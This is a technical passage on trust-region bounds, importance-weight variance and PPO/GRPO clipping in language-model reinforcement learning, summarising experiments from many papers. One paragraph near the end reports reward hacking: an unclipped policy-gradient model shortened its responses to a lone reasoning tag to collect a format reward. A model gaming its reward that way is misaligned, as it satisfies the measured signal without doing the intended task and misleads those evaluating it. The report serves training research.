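A second obstacle is that these bounds depend on the largest divergence at any token, which an average can hide. Li and colleagues give the example of a context that almost never occurs but in which the two policies differ by a KL of 1, so the average divergence is close to zero while the maximum is 1. Qi and colleagues also offer a bound based on the average divergence, 4ξ times the expected sum of total variation distances over a response. The surrogate's predicted gain is at most half that amount, so this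 version can bound the damage from an update but can never guarantee an improvement.

Many training runs with long responses are stable even though the bounds don't guarantee it, because the bounds assume that the changes at thousands of tokens combine in the worst possible way. The steps people take in practice are far outside the guaranteed range, so they have to find out by experiment which learning rates work.

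### Distance in parameters and distance in behaviour

The trust region limits how much the policy's probabilities change, which can be very different from how much its parameters change, the quantity a learning rate controls. For example, if a policy chooses between two tokens with a single logit, raising the logit from 0 to 1 moves the first token's probability from 0.5 to 0.73, a KL divergence of 0.12. Raising it from 6 to 7 moves the probability from 0.9975 to 0.9991, a KL divergence of 0.0009. The same change in the parameter produces a KL divergence about 130 times larger in the first case.

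For a small parameter change Δθ, the relation between the two is

KL(π_old ‖ π) ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

F is the *Fisher information matrix*, the average over the policy's own samples of ∇ log π multiplied by its transpose. The first-order term is zero because the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero when the parameters have not changed. F measures how sensitive the policy is to a parameter change in each direction. If F is 100 along one direction and 0.01 along another, a step of the same length produces 10,000 times as much divergence along the first.

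The formula also implies that divergence grows with the square of the step. In the three-token example from the first section, one update at a learning rate of 0.1 moved the policy by a KL of about 0.0007. At a learning rate of 1, the same update would move it by about 0.075, over a hundred times as far. A learning rate that looks only slightly too high can therefore quickly bring the policy to the limit of the trust region.

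TRPO uses F to choose both the direction and the length of each step. It approximately solves F x = ∇L, which favours directions that raise the surrogate with little change in behaviour, and then scales x to hit the KL limit. Because the quadratic formula is approximate, a final line search shortens the step until the surrogate improves and the actual KL is within the limit. Schulman and colleagues report that without this search the algorithm occasionally took steps that caused a "catastrophic degradation of performance".

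They also compared TRPO with the natural policy gradient, which uses the same matrix, F, but a fixed step-size coefficient. TRPO solved two of the harder robot tasks, hopping and walking, while the natural gradient never produced a gait that moved forward on either, even with the best coefficient from a search. So enforcing the limit at every update mattered, as well as knowing the sensitive directions. Their largest network had 33,500 parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, F would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. TRPO never stores F, but its repeated calculations with F are hard to scale.

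### The cost of moving one probability

The geometry is simpler if one looks at probabilities directly. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, prove a result about changing the probability of one outcome from p to p + δ. Probabilities add up to one, so the other outcomes have to lose δ between them. For small changes, the KL divergence is approximately half the sum of each squared change divided by the original probability. The smallest total comes from shrinking all the other outcomes in proportion, which gives

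KL ≥ about ½ ( δ²/p + δ²/(1 − p) ) = δ² / ( 2p(1 − p) )

Let δ be 0.01. At p = 0.5, the minimum KL is 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. At p = 0.95, it is 0.0001 / 0.095, or about 0.001, which is five times as much. The actual KL can be higher. For example, if the token at 0.5 gained its 0.01 entirely from a token that had a probability of 0.02, the KL would be about 0.004.

Raising a response's probability from 0.95 to 0.96 is a large change because it cuts the combined probability of all other responses by a fifth. Zhang and colleagues conclude that responses already very likely under the policy are the riskiest to train on, and they build a method that skips them.

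The theorem alone doesn't establish that conclusion, because it compares equal changes in probability, and training doesn't produce equal changes. Raising a probability by 0.01 requires raising the logit by about 0.04 at p = 0.5 and by about 0.23 at p = 0.95. For a given change in the logit, the KL is about ½ p(1 − p) times the square of that change, which is smallest when p is near 0 or 1, as in the two-token example above. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the raw gradients on confident tokens are small, but argue that Adam largely removes the effect of gradient size. That is plausible, but Adam rescales each parameter, not each token, and all tokens share the same parameters. How much one update changes a confident token's probability therefore depends on the model and the rest of the batch.

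### When a few responses dominate the batch

The methods so far treat averages as if the trainer knew them exactly. In practice it estimates them from a batch, and importance weights can make those estimates very noisy. The average weight under the old policy is always 1. Its variance, as *RL-PLUS* (2025) shows in a short proof, equals the chi-squared divergence between the two policies:

variance = Σ π² / π_old − 1

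The policy in the first section moved from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). The weights are therefore 0.4, 2 and 1, and their variance is 0.48.

The importance weights can have a large variance even when the KL divergence is small. Suppose a token's probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred. KL(π ‖ π_old) is only about 0.08, but the variance of the weights is about 100. Nearly every batch would lack the token, and a batch that included it would give it a weight of 10,000. *Sample complexity of variance-reduced policy gradient* (2026) notes that the variance is infinite for some simple policies over continuous actions. With a softmax over a finite vocabulary, the variance is always finite but can still be very large.

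Length makes the problem much worse. The exact weight for a whole response is the product of its token ratios, so small differences multiply. Suppose that each token's ratio is either slightly above or slightly below 1, with equal chances and independently of the others:

| Response length | Median weight, ratios 0.98 or 1.02 | Variance | Median weight, ratios 0.95 or 1.05 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
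| 100 tokens | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 11 |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.14 | 54 | 0.000004 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |

The average weight is 1 in every row, but at 10,000 tokens most responses have weights close to zero, and a few very rare ones have weights large enough to keep the average at 1. The numbers are only illustrative because real token ratios are not independent, but the pattern is general. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) derives the same exponential growth in a solvable example and finds that a common remedy, dividing the weights by their sum, doesn't remove it. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) proves that, under mild conditions, the variance grows exponentially with length while the weight of a typical sequence shrinks towards zero.

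A convenient way to express the damage is the *effective sample size*:

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

If a batch has eight responses, seven with a weight of 0.5 and one with a weight of 4.5, the effective sample size (ESS) is 64 / 22, or about 2.9. The gradient is about as noisy as one from three equally weighted responses.

In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the effective sample size (ESS) while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. The rollouts came from a policy up to 10 updates old, and the researchers capped the whole-response weights at 8. The ESS first declined and then collapsed. The KL divergence between the older policy and the one being trained spiked, and training reward and validation accuracy dropped abruptly. The researchers take this as evidence that noisy updates dominated by a few responses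 cause collapse. The order of events fits that explanation, but the ESS and the KL divergence both measure the gap between the same two policies, so the early fall in the ESS could also be an early sign that the policy was already changing too fast.

PPO and GRPO avoid the product of ratios by weighting each token by its own ratio alone. This keeps the variance far lower, but it is the same approximation that defines the surrogate, and it ignores how the policies differ on the tokens before and after that one. Weighting whole responses removes this error but brings back the exponential variance. With either weighting, the corresponding problem grows as the policies diverge.

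### Three dangers that need separate treatment

A *step that is too large for the local approximation* can ruin a policy even in fully on-policy training. Every importance ratio is exactly 1 when the trainer computes the gradient, so the importance weights add no noise. But even if the gradient points in the right direction, too high a learning rate can move the policy so far that its performance drops sharply.

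*Overuse of the same batch* can do similar damage even when each step is small enough to be safe on its own. If eight updates all move the parameters the same way by the same amount, the total KL divergence is about 64 times that of one update. Repetition also amplifies chance patterns. If a harmless token appears only in high-scoring responses, it gets a positive advantage, and every further pass over the batch makes it more likely. Correcting this mistake requires fresh rollouts, which would probably include the token in some poor responses as well.

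Importance weights can have high variance even if each rollout is used only once and the latest update was small. When generation and training run at the same time, rollouts may be many updates old when they reach the trainer, and a few of them can dominate the first gradient computed from them.

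## What PPO clipping does, and what it does not guarantee

PPO's clipping rule is mainly meant to limit the overuse of a single batch. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set proportion in the direction its advantage favours, further movement that way no longer increases the objective. The rule adds very little computation, but unlike TRPO, it includes no final check on how far the policy actually moved.

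### The clipped objective

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced each token's term ρA in the surrogate objective with

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

The clip function leaves ρ alone if it lies inside the range and otherwise returns the nearer end of the range. The trainer averages these terms over the batch and maximizes the result. With ε = 0.2, the value the paper suggests, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. That gives four cases outside the range:

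| Advantage | Ratio | What has happened to the token | ρA | Clipped term | Minimum | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.3 | Good, and already more likely | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Zero |
| +1 | 0.7 | Good, but less likely | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Active |
| −1 | 0.7 | Bad, and already less likely | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | Zero |
| −1 | 1.3 | Bad, but more likely | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Active |

The gradient is zero where the clipped term is the smaller one, because that term is constant. This happens only when the token's probability has already moved far enough in the favoured direction. If it has moved the wrong way, the gradient still pushes it back. Clipping therefore applies on only one side for each token. As *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) explains, the gradient remains active for every ratio from 0 to 1 + ε when the advantage is positive, and for every ratio above 1 − ε when it is negative.

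Taking the minimum preserves the gradient in the two corrective cases. Without it, the objective would be clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A, and the gradient would be zero in all four rows. If other updates had lowered a good token's ratio to 0.7, the gradient would not raise it again. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tried this version on six simulated robot tasks, and it failed on all six.

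Because PPO takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, its objective never exceeds the unclipped surrogate, which is why Schulman and colleagues call it a pessimistic bound. But the surrogate can be far higher than the true reward, as it was in the emoji example, so the bound does not guarantee a high true reward.

Where the gradient is active, it equals ρA ∇ log π. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the ratio ρ therefore scales the gradient as well as determining when it is switched off. This scaling makes corrections uneven. A token with positive advantage whose ratio has fallen to 0.01 gets a hundredth of the gradient it would get at a ratio of 1, so it recovers slowly, while a token with negative advantage and a ratio of 10 gets ten times as much.

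Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, show that a KL penalty with a separate coefficient for each token can reproduce the gradient of the clipped objective exactly. The coefficient is zero in the active cases and −ρA in the other two, where it cancels the token's gradient. On five robot tasks, the two forms gave indistinguishable training curves. Clipping still differs from an ordinary KL penalty in two ways. When a token with positive advantage is clipped, its coefficient is negative, which an ordinary penalty's never is. The total gradient beyond the clipping boundary is also zero, whereas an ordinary KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the old one, more strongly as the two diverge.

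### One batch through eight updates

On the first update, the policy is still the old policy, so every ratio is 1 and clipping does nothing. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) stresses that this step is therefore the same as it would be without clipping, and that its length depends on the slope of the objective and on the optimizer.

In the three-token example from the first section, the old policy gives "no" a probability of 0.3, and the advantage of "no" is 0.7. Suppose the trainer reuses this rollout for eight updates of plain gradient ascent at a learning rate of 0.1.

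| Updates completed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio with clipping | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Ratio without clipping | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.24 | 1.31 | 1.38 | 1.45 | 1.52 |

The two runs are identical for four updates. The fourth moves the ratio from 1.18, inside the clipping range, to 1.24, outside it, because clipping depends on the ratio before the step. From the fifth update on, clipping removes the gradient, so the token's ratio stays at 1.24.

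At a learning rate of 1, the first update takes the ratio to 1.61. Clipping then prevents further movement but doesn't undo that step. The clipped run at the high learning rate ends up further from the old policy than the unclipped run did after eight updates at the low learning rate. Clipping limits how far repeated updates on the same batch can move the policy, but it doesn't limit the size of a single step.

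Schulman and colleagues set out to solve a problem with updating a policy repeatedly on the same data. They report that taking many steps on one batch with the ordinary policy gradient often led to "destructively large policy updates". Their robot experiments made ten passes over each batch of 2,048 time steps in mini-batches of 64, for a total of 320 updates per batch. Clipping could act on all but the first.

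Language-model training usually reuses data much less. In the Llama 2 run from the first section, the trainer made eight updates per batch but used each rollout only once, so no token had contributed to an update before the trainer reached its mini-batch. A token's ratio could still have left the clipping range by then, because earlier mini-batches had changed the parameters that all tokens share. In a fully on-policy run, where the trainer makes only one update per batch, clipping has no effect, provided the sampling and training software compute the same probabilities.

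### The comparison in the original paper

Schulman and colleagues compared clipping with KL penalties and with no constraint. The penalties measured divergence from the old policy, not from a fixed reference. The adaptive version halved its coefficient when the divergence was well below a target and doubled it when the divergence was well above. Each setting ran on seven simulated robot tasks, with three random seeds and a million time steps per run. They rescaled each task's scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, then averaged each setting's 21 runs.

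| Constraint | Average score at each setting |
|---|---|
| None | −0.39 |
| Clipping | 0.76 (ε = 0.1), **0.82** (ε = 0.2), 0.70 (ε = 0.3) |
| Adaptive KL penalty | 0.68 (target 0.003), 0.74 (0.01), 0.71 (0.03) |
| Fixed KL penalty | 0.62 (β = 0.3), 0.71 (β = 1), 0.72 (β = 3), 0.69 (β = 10) |

The paper attributes the negative average score of −0.39 to one task, HalfCheetah, where the unconstrained policy ended up far worse than random. The seven scores add up to −2.73, so if the other six were between 0 and 1, HalfCheetah's was between about −2.7 and −8.7. The policies for the other six tasks could have been useless or nearly perfect. The result therefore shows that removing the constraint can be catastrophic, but not how often this happens.

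Clipping's lead over the KL penalties is also modest and depends on ε. At 0.3, clipping scored below four of the seven penalty settings.

The researchers tuned ε, β and the KL target, but they kept the learning rate at 3 × 10⁻⁴ and the number of passes at ten for every method. This is a further problem with the unconstrained runs, because a method without any constraint probably needs smaller or fewer steps, which the fixed settings ruled out.

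### How tokens leave the range

Clipping sets a token's own gradient to zero once its probability ratio has moved too far, but gradients from other tokens can still move the ratio further. Wang and colleagues prove that a small enough step moves an out-of-range ratio further out whenever the gradient of the whole batch points in the same direction as the token's own unclipped gradient. This condition held 25% to 45% of the time in about a million samples from their benchmark tasks. An optimizer with momentum adds to this movement because it keeps applying part of the earlier gradients after clipping has set the current one to zero.

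The measured ratios fit this explanation. Although the upper clipping limit was 1.2, the largest ratios exceeded 4 on all six robot tasks. On three of the tasks, more than 30% of ratios were outside the clipping range by the end of an iteration.

Even if every sampled token stayed inside the range, the KL divergence could be arbitrarily large. In the three-token example, suppose the rollout contains "no", which keeps its probability of 0.3, so its ratio is 1. If "maybe" falls from 0.2 to 0.0001 and "yes" gains the difference, KL(π_old ‖ π) is 1.35. If "maybe" falls to one in a million, it is 2.27. Wang and colleagues prove that the divergence has no upper limit for any policy with at least three actions. This is possible because clipping applies only to the sampled token at each position. Keeping the ratio of every token in the vocabulary above 0.8 would limit the divergence to at most −log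 0.8, or 0.22.

*You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) makes a similar point using total variation distance. Keeping the ratios between 0.5 and 2 would enforce a trust region in that distance. But the maximum ratios above 4 in the robot tasks suggest that clipping often fails to keep them in that range through repeated passes over the data.

Wang and colleagues proposed two changes to PPO. The first, a rollback, reverses the slope of the objective outside the clipping range, so the update pushes a token back instead of leaving it alone. The second triggers the constraint based on the KL divergence at each state instead of the ratio of one action. Their final method, Truly PPO, combines the two, applying a KL penalty only when the divergence exceeds a threshold and the surrogate has improved. Over ten seeds, it scored about 15% higher than PPO on Hopper and 25% higher on Walker2d,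 but slightly lower on Swimmer.

Their results also show that imperfect clipping is much better than none. When they widened ε to 0.6 or removed clipping, ratios and divergences grew far larger, and the runs fluctuated wildly and failed on every task.

### Dual clipping

PPO's standard clipped objective has no limit only when a token with a negative advantage has become much more likely. With an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 10, the objective is −10 and the gradient is ten times as large as it would be at a ratio of 1. The update correctly lowers the token's probability towards its old value, but a few such tokens can dominate a batch and make the step far too large.

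Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this problem while training agents for the video game Honor of Kings. Their system generated games and trained on them at the same time, so the data came from many versions of the policy, some very different from the current one. For negative advantages they added a second limit:

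max( min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ), cA )

They used ε = 0.2 and c = 3. For the token with a ratio of 10, the objective is now the constant −3, so the gradient is zero.

Dual clipping partly removes the correction that the minimum in PPO's objective preserves. Once a bad token has become more than three times as likely, it gets no correction from the rollout in which it was found to be bad. Fresh rollouts can still correct it, since the token is now more likely to appear in them and its ratio starts again from 1. The trade-off makes most sense when data are stale and extreme ratios are common.

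The trained agents won 2,096 of 2,100 public matches against strong players. Ye and colleagues tested what three parts of the network contributed by adding each one separately to a version without any of them. They don't report a run without dual clipping, so we don't know how much it contributed to the agents' success.

### Clipping compared with PPO's other details

PPO implementations clip several things, and a run "without clipping" may lack only one of them:

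| What the trainer clips | Rule | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Importance ratio | Zero gradient once a token has moved past the range in the favoured direction | Repeated gains from one batch |
| Gradient | Shrink the whole gradient if its norm exceeds a limit, such as 0.5 | The effect of one unusually large gradient, including on the first update |
| Reward | Cut rewards off at fixed values, such as −10 and 10 | Extreme advantages caused by outlying rewards |
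| Value loss | Zero gradient once the critic's prediction has moved more than ε towards its target | Changes in the critic |

Because Adam cancels the overall scale of the gradient, gradient clipping matters mostly when one gradient is much larger than the recent ones.

Engstrom and colleagues listed nine such details in the standard PPO code that the original paper barely described or left out. The nine include the last three rows of the table, as well as reward scaling, a particular way of initializing the network, and a learning rate that declines during training. The researchers then tested these details separately from ratio clipping on three robot tasks, training at least 80 agents for each score.

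| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score: standard PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| Score: ratio clipping, none of the details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| Score: no ratio clipping, best mix of details | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| Policy learning rate: standard PPO | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Policy learning rate: no ratio clipping | 7.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

The version with the details but no ratio clipping beat the version with only ratio clipping on all three tasks. It was clearly worse than standard PPO only on Walker2d, and the confidence intervals overlap on the other two tasks. Adding the details to TRPO raised its Humanoid score from 586 to 1,030, well above PPO's. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that ratio clipping is not necessary for high performance.

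This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, whose runs failed without clipping, and the HalfCheetah result from 2017. The learning rates in the last two rows suggest an explanation. Engstrom and colleagues tuned each method separately, and the best unclipped runs used policy learning rates 5 to 7.5 times lower than standard PPO's. Those runs also limited the gradient norm, which the standard PPO runs in this comparison did not. So a policy can do well without ratio clipping if other settings keep its steps small. The experiment does not rule out that clipping is what lets a policy take larger steps without collapsing, because it compared each method's best score rather than their behavior at the same high learning rate.

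Engstrom and colleagues also measured how far the policy moved. At the tuned settings, PPO kept the average KL divergence between successive policies low, although its largest probability ratios repeatedly exceeded the clipping limit. With the same clipping rule, the divergence peaked halfway through the run and then fell when PPO included the implementation details, but kept rising when they were removed. The researchers suspect that this dependence on the optimizer is part of why PPO is so sensitive to its learning rate.

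### When the network stops telling situations apart

An update on one token can push another token's probability ratio out of the clipping range only if their gradients overlap, and the overlap depends on how the network represents the two situations. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues trained PPO on six Atari games and four simulated robot tasks, with five seeds per setting and a constant learning rate. They varied the number of passes over each batch and tracked the rank of the policy's last hidden layer, which is the number of dimensions needed to capture 99% of the layer's variation across inputs.

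Performance collapsed in three of the six games and three of the four robot tasks. The rank had usually been falling before the collapse, and it declined in five of the six games. More passes per batch made the collapse happen sooner, but with long enough training, performance collapsed at every number of passes tested.

In the worst cases, every unit in the last hidden layer was inactive, so the policy gave the same nearly random distribution over actions whatever was on the screen. The policy's entropy was high, unlike in entropy collapse.

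The clipping rule failed at about the same time. While the representations were healthy, the ratios below the clip range showed no clear relation to rank. Near the collapse, these ratios fell far below the range.

Moalla and colleagues explain the breakdown with a small model. Suppose that only one unit still works, and that its output is 1 in situation X and 3 in situation Y. There are two actions, and the same weight u, multiplied by the unit's output, decides between them in both situations. At u = 0 each action has a probability of 0.5. Now suppose the first action has a positive advantage in both situations, so that both push u up:

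- At u = 0.14, the ratio in Y reaches 1.2, and clipping removes Y's gradient. The ratio in X is only about 1.07.
- X is still inside the range, so it keeps pushing until u = 0.41, where its own ratio reaches 1.2.
- By then, the ratio in Y is 1.54.

Clipping worked as designed on each situation, but Y still ended up far outside the range. In a healthy network, the gradients from different situations overlap less, so this interference is weaker.

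To test the explanation, the researchers added a penalty on changes in the network's activations between the old policy and the current one. On two games where PPO had collapsed, no run collapsed with the penalty, and probability ratios exceeded the clipping range by less. This supports a causal role for the representations but is not conclusive, because the penalty also directly limits how much the policy's outputs can change.

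Moalla and colleagues used small networks without normalization layers and did not test transformers, the architecture behind language models. Language models also start from rich pretrained representations and train for far fewer updates, so the slow decline seen in these experiments may not occur. But interference through shared parameters doesn't depend on that decline, and large language models have many shared parameters.

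### Bias and the choice of clip range

Two mathematical analyses from 2026 describe what happens to the gradient as the trainer reuses a batch. Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, treat each batch as one true policy-gradient step followed by steps that become more and more biased. They prove that the bias is at most proportional to the distance between the current and old parameters. If the trainer could compute these gradients exactly, the smallest squared gradient of the true reward during training would be at most

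2Δ / (ηCK) + η² (K − 1)(2K − 1) R²G² / 6

Here η is the learning rate, C the number of batches, K the number of updates per batch, and Δ the gap between the initial reward and the best possible one. R and G are constants of the problem. A small value means the policy is near a point where the reward is locally flat.

Making more updates per batch shrinks the first term and increases the second. The factor (K − 1)(2K − 1) / 6 is 0 for K = 1 update, 17.5 for 8 and about 34,000 for 320. The best balance keeps ηK roughly constant, so doubling the number of updates per batch means roughly halving the learning rate.

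The proof requires a small learning rate and covers a simplified rule that zeroes the gradient on both sides of the clipping range, whatever the sign of the advantage. This rule omits the minimum in PPO's objective, and it failed on all six of Wang and colleagues' tasks. A convergence proof of this kind is therefore weak evidence about stability at the settings people use.

Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, analyse the actual rule, along with a critic that learns at the same time. Their bound contains an error that more training doesn't remove. Two of its parts come from the drift between old and current policy and from clipping:

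constant × κ × [ (1 + √H)² + (1 + 1/ε)² ]

κ is a limit on the average KL divergence from the old policy, and H is the number of steps in an episode, which for a language model is the length of the response. The clipping part increases as the range gets narrower: (1 + 1/ε)² is 36 at ε = 0.2, 121 at 0.1 and 441 at 0.05. For a given amount of drift, a narrower range can leave more tokens outside it. Clipping then deletes more of their gradients, and what remains can point further away from the true gradient.

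A smaller ε is therefore not necessarily safer. But the formula gives only an upper limit on the error, and Su and colleagues caution that the actual bias may not follow it. The formula also holds κ fixed, whereas in practice a narrower range tends to reduce the drift too.

For long responses, the clip range hardly matters in this bound. At 1,000 tokens, (1 + √H)² is about 1,064, nearly 30 times the clipping part at ε = 0.2. Only lowering κ shrinks both parts, and the analysis assumes that limit instead of deriving it from clipping. The limit has to be enforced another way, such as by ending the updates on a batch when the measured divergence gets too high. The practical checklist in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends tracking an approximate KL divergence because the policy can move destructively even with clipping.

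## What happens when clipping is removed or put under strain

Researchers have tested clipping on language models by removing it from a working algorithm and by reusing each batch of rollouts so heavily that clipping no longer kept the policy stable. Four such studies seem to contradict one another. Removing clipping did no harm in one study, but in another it made training unstable at the same learning rate and with the same number of updates per batch.

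### Opposite results at two updates per batch

In 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues argued that clipping is rarely necessary in RLHF. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO against a learned reward, using a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, two gradient steps per batch and a KL penalty with β = 0.10. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average. Turning it off for both the policy and the critic hardly changed the reward curve. When they also removed the importance ratio, which left the ordinary policy gradient, the reward rose slightly.

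They attributed this to the pretrained model concentrating its probability on a few tokens. After the first token of a response, the most likely next token had about 60% of the probability on average, and the top 16 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary had more than 90%. With probability this concentrated, they expected few destructively large updates.

The reward curves come from the reward model used in training, so they might not show overoptimization. The simpler method, a policy gradient without clipping or ratios, also did better when a separate model judged the responses. It beat the dataset's preferred answers 52% of the time, compared with 32% for PPO. PPO's responses had shrunk to an average of 16.5 tokens, compared with 39 for the policy gradient.

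Zhang and colleagues got the opposite result with the same learning rate and two updates per batch. They used GRPO without a KL penalty to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target and a program checks the answer. Without clipping, the reward became highly unstable within 300 steps.

The result depended on how they calculated the advantages. Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the group's standard deviation, finished 300 steps with a reward of 0.73 without clipping and 0.74 with it. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to Dr. GRPO's smaller updates. If one response in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is 0.875 under Dr. GRPO and 2.65 under GRPO. If four are correct, each correct response has an advantage of 0.5 under Dr. GRPO and 1 under GRPO.

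That explanation has a weakness, because the runs used AdamW, which cancels any factor common to all gradients but not the uneven weighting between groups. Compared with Dr. GRPO, GRPO gives the group with one correct answer about 1.5 times as much extra weight as the evenly split group. This may matter, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it separately, and Dr. GRPO might also have failed in a longer run.

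Clipping is not always necessary even when advantages are divided by the standard deviation. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model with ordinary GRPO advantages and automatically checked answers. They compared five clipping settings, including no clipping. The unclipped model stayed stable and had the second-highest average scores on mathematics benchmarks. They conclude that removing clipping is safe when there are few off-policy updates. This conclusion fits the experiments of Ahmadian and colleagues but not the Countdown runs.

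### Removing the ratio but keeping the clipping

Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of GRPO in which the importance ratio still triggers clipping but no longer multiplies the gradients. Training was about as stable as before, and the reward was only slightly lower. They found the same for Dr. GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, which uses one ratio for a whole response.

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on school mathematics problems. In several off-policy settings, clipped methods performed almost identically with and without the importance-sampling ratio as a multiplier, while REINFORCE, which uses neither clipping nor the ratio, collapsed.

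A third study, *CPGD* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025), found that the multiplier itself could be harmful. The study used mathematics problems to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that can read images. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and the response followed the required format. The learning rate was 10⁻⁶, and there was no penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

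The reported rollout and training batch sizes are both 128, with eight responses per prompt. The training batch probably counts responses rather than prompts, which gives eight updates per rollout batch. If both sizes counted prompts, there would be only one update and the trainer's ratios would all be 1, but clipping affected about 1% of them.

The stability results below come from runs of ten training episodes. The last column comes from a separate comparison after five episodes, where 1.00 is the base model's average performance on six benchmarks.

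| Method | Ratio multiplies the gradient | Clipping | Stability | Score after five episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Collapsed | 1.06 |
| GRPO without clipping | Yes | No | Collapsed | Not given |
| GRPO with dual clipping | Yes | Yes, plus a limit of 3 for negative advantages | Stable | Not given |
| Plain policy gradient | No | No | Stable, but trivially short responses | 0.89 |
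| Policy gradient with clipping | No | Yes | Stable | 1.11 |
| CPGD (clipping plus a penalty on drift from the old policy) | No | Yes | Stable | 1.11 |

GRPO collapsed despite clipping. Liu and colleagues attribute this to tokens that have a negative advantage but have become much more likely. The success of dual clipping, which limits the effect of exactly these tokens, supports their explanation. This result also provides the comparison missing from the Honor of Kings experiments. GRPO was still ahead of the base model after five episodes, so a shorter experiment might have missed the collapse.

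The plain policy gradient failed in a different way. Its responses shrank until some contained only the tag that marks the start of the reasoning, which was enough to earn the format reward. The damage didn't show in accuracy on the benchmark closest to the training problems, where the plain version scored 65.9, almost the same as the clipped version's 66.2 and well above the base model's 53.6. On olympiad problems it scored 8.0, against 20.8 with clipping and 20.2 for the base model. In this setting, clipping kept the model from exploiting a loophole in the reward. Clipping doesn't always prevent short responses, since PPO's responses in the 2024 experiments were very short with clipping on.

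In one direct measurement, the ratio became less useful as the policy moved further from the one that produced the data, contrary to what both Zhang and Liu expect. Xie, Boluki and colleagues (2026), in *Ratio-Free Policy Optimization*, took a checkpoint from a GRPO run and made up to 31 updates on a single batch of rollouts. During these updates, they compared the gradient from that batch, with and without the ratio, to a gradient from fresh rollouts. After four to eight updates, the gradient with the ratio had the smaller mean squared error. After 16 and 31 updates, the gradient without it had an error 1.3 times smaller, and the difference grew to 2.5 times at a checkpoint from their own method.

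This is probably because the per-token ratio corrects only part of the mismatch while adding more and more noise. These measurements cover only two checkpoints. Xie and colleagues built a method on this idea that drops the ratio but still ignores a token once its probability has moved too far in the direction of its advantage. In ablations, they found that this limit was necessary for stability, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues that the limit matters more than the multiplier.

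### Reusing a batch up to 16 times

Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, put clipping under more strain. They trained 80 reasoning models, half with GRPO and half with a method that replaces clipping with a quadratic penalty:

ρA − ( |A| / 2ε ) (ρ − 1)²

With an advantage of 1 and ε = 0.2, the slope of this objective with respect to the ratio is 1 at a ratio of 1, 0.5 at 1.1, zero at 1.2 and −0.5 at 1.3. Clipping keeps the slope at 1 up to a ratio of 1.2, then sets it to zero. The penalty weakens the update before the ratio reaches the limit and pulls the ratio back if it goes past. The objective peaks at 1 + ε for any positive advantage and at 1 − ε for any negative one, because the penalty grows in proportion to the advantage's size.

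In 48 of the runs, the trainer made 2, 4, 8 or 16 passes over each batch of 128 mathematics problems, with one update per pass. The reward was based on automatic answer checks, with no KL penalty. The table gives the final percentage accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. "Base" models were only pretrained, while "instruct" models were also trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Before training | GRPO, 4 passes | GRPO, 8 | GRPO, 16 | Quadratic penalty, 4 passes | Quadratic penalty, 8 | Quadratic penalty, 16 |
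|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B base | 0.2 | 55.8 | 12.0 | 7.4 | 57.4 | 53.0 | 38.0 |
| 1.5B instruct | 52.8 | 54.4 | 37.0 | 10.0 | 53.4 | 52.4 | 50.0 |
| 3B base | 67.3 | 64.8 | 46.2 | 22.0 | 61.6 | 59.4 | 60.4 |
| 3B instruct | 64.5 | 61.2 | 45.0 | 8.0 | 67.4 | 66.0 | 55.8 |
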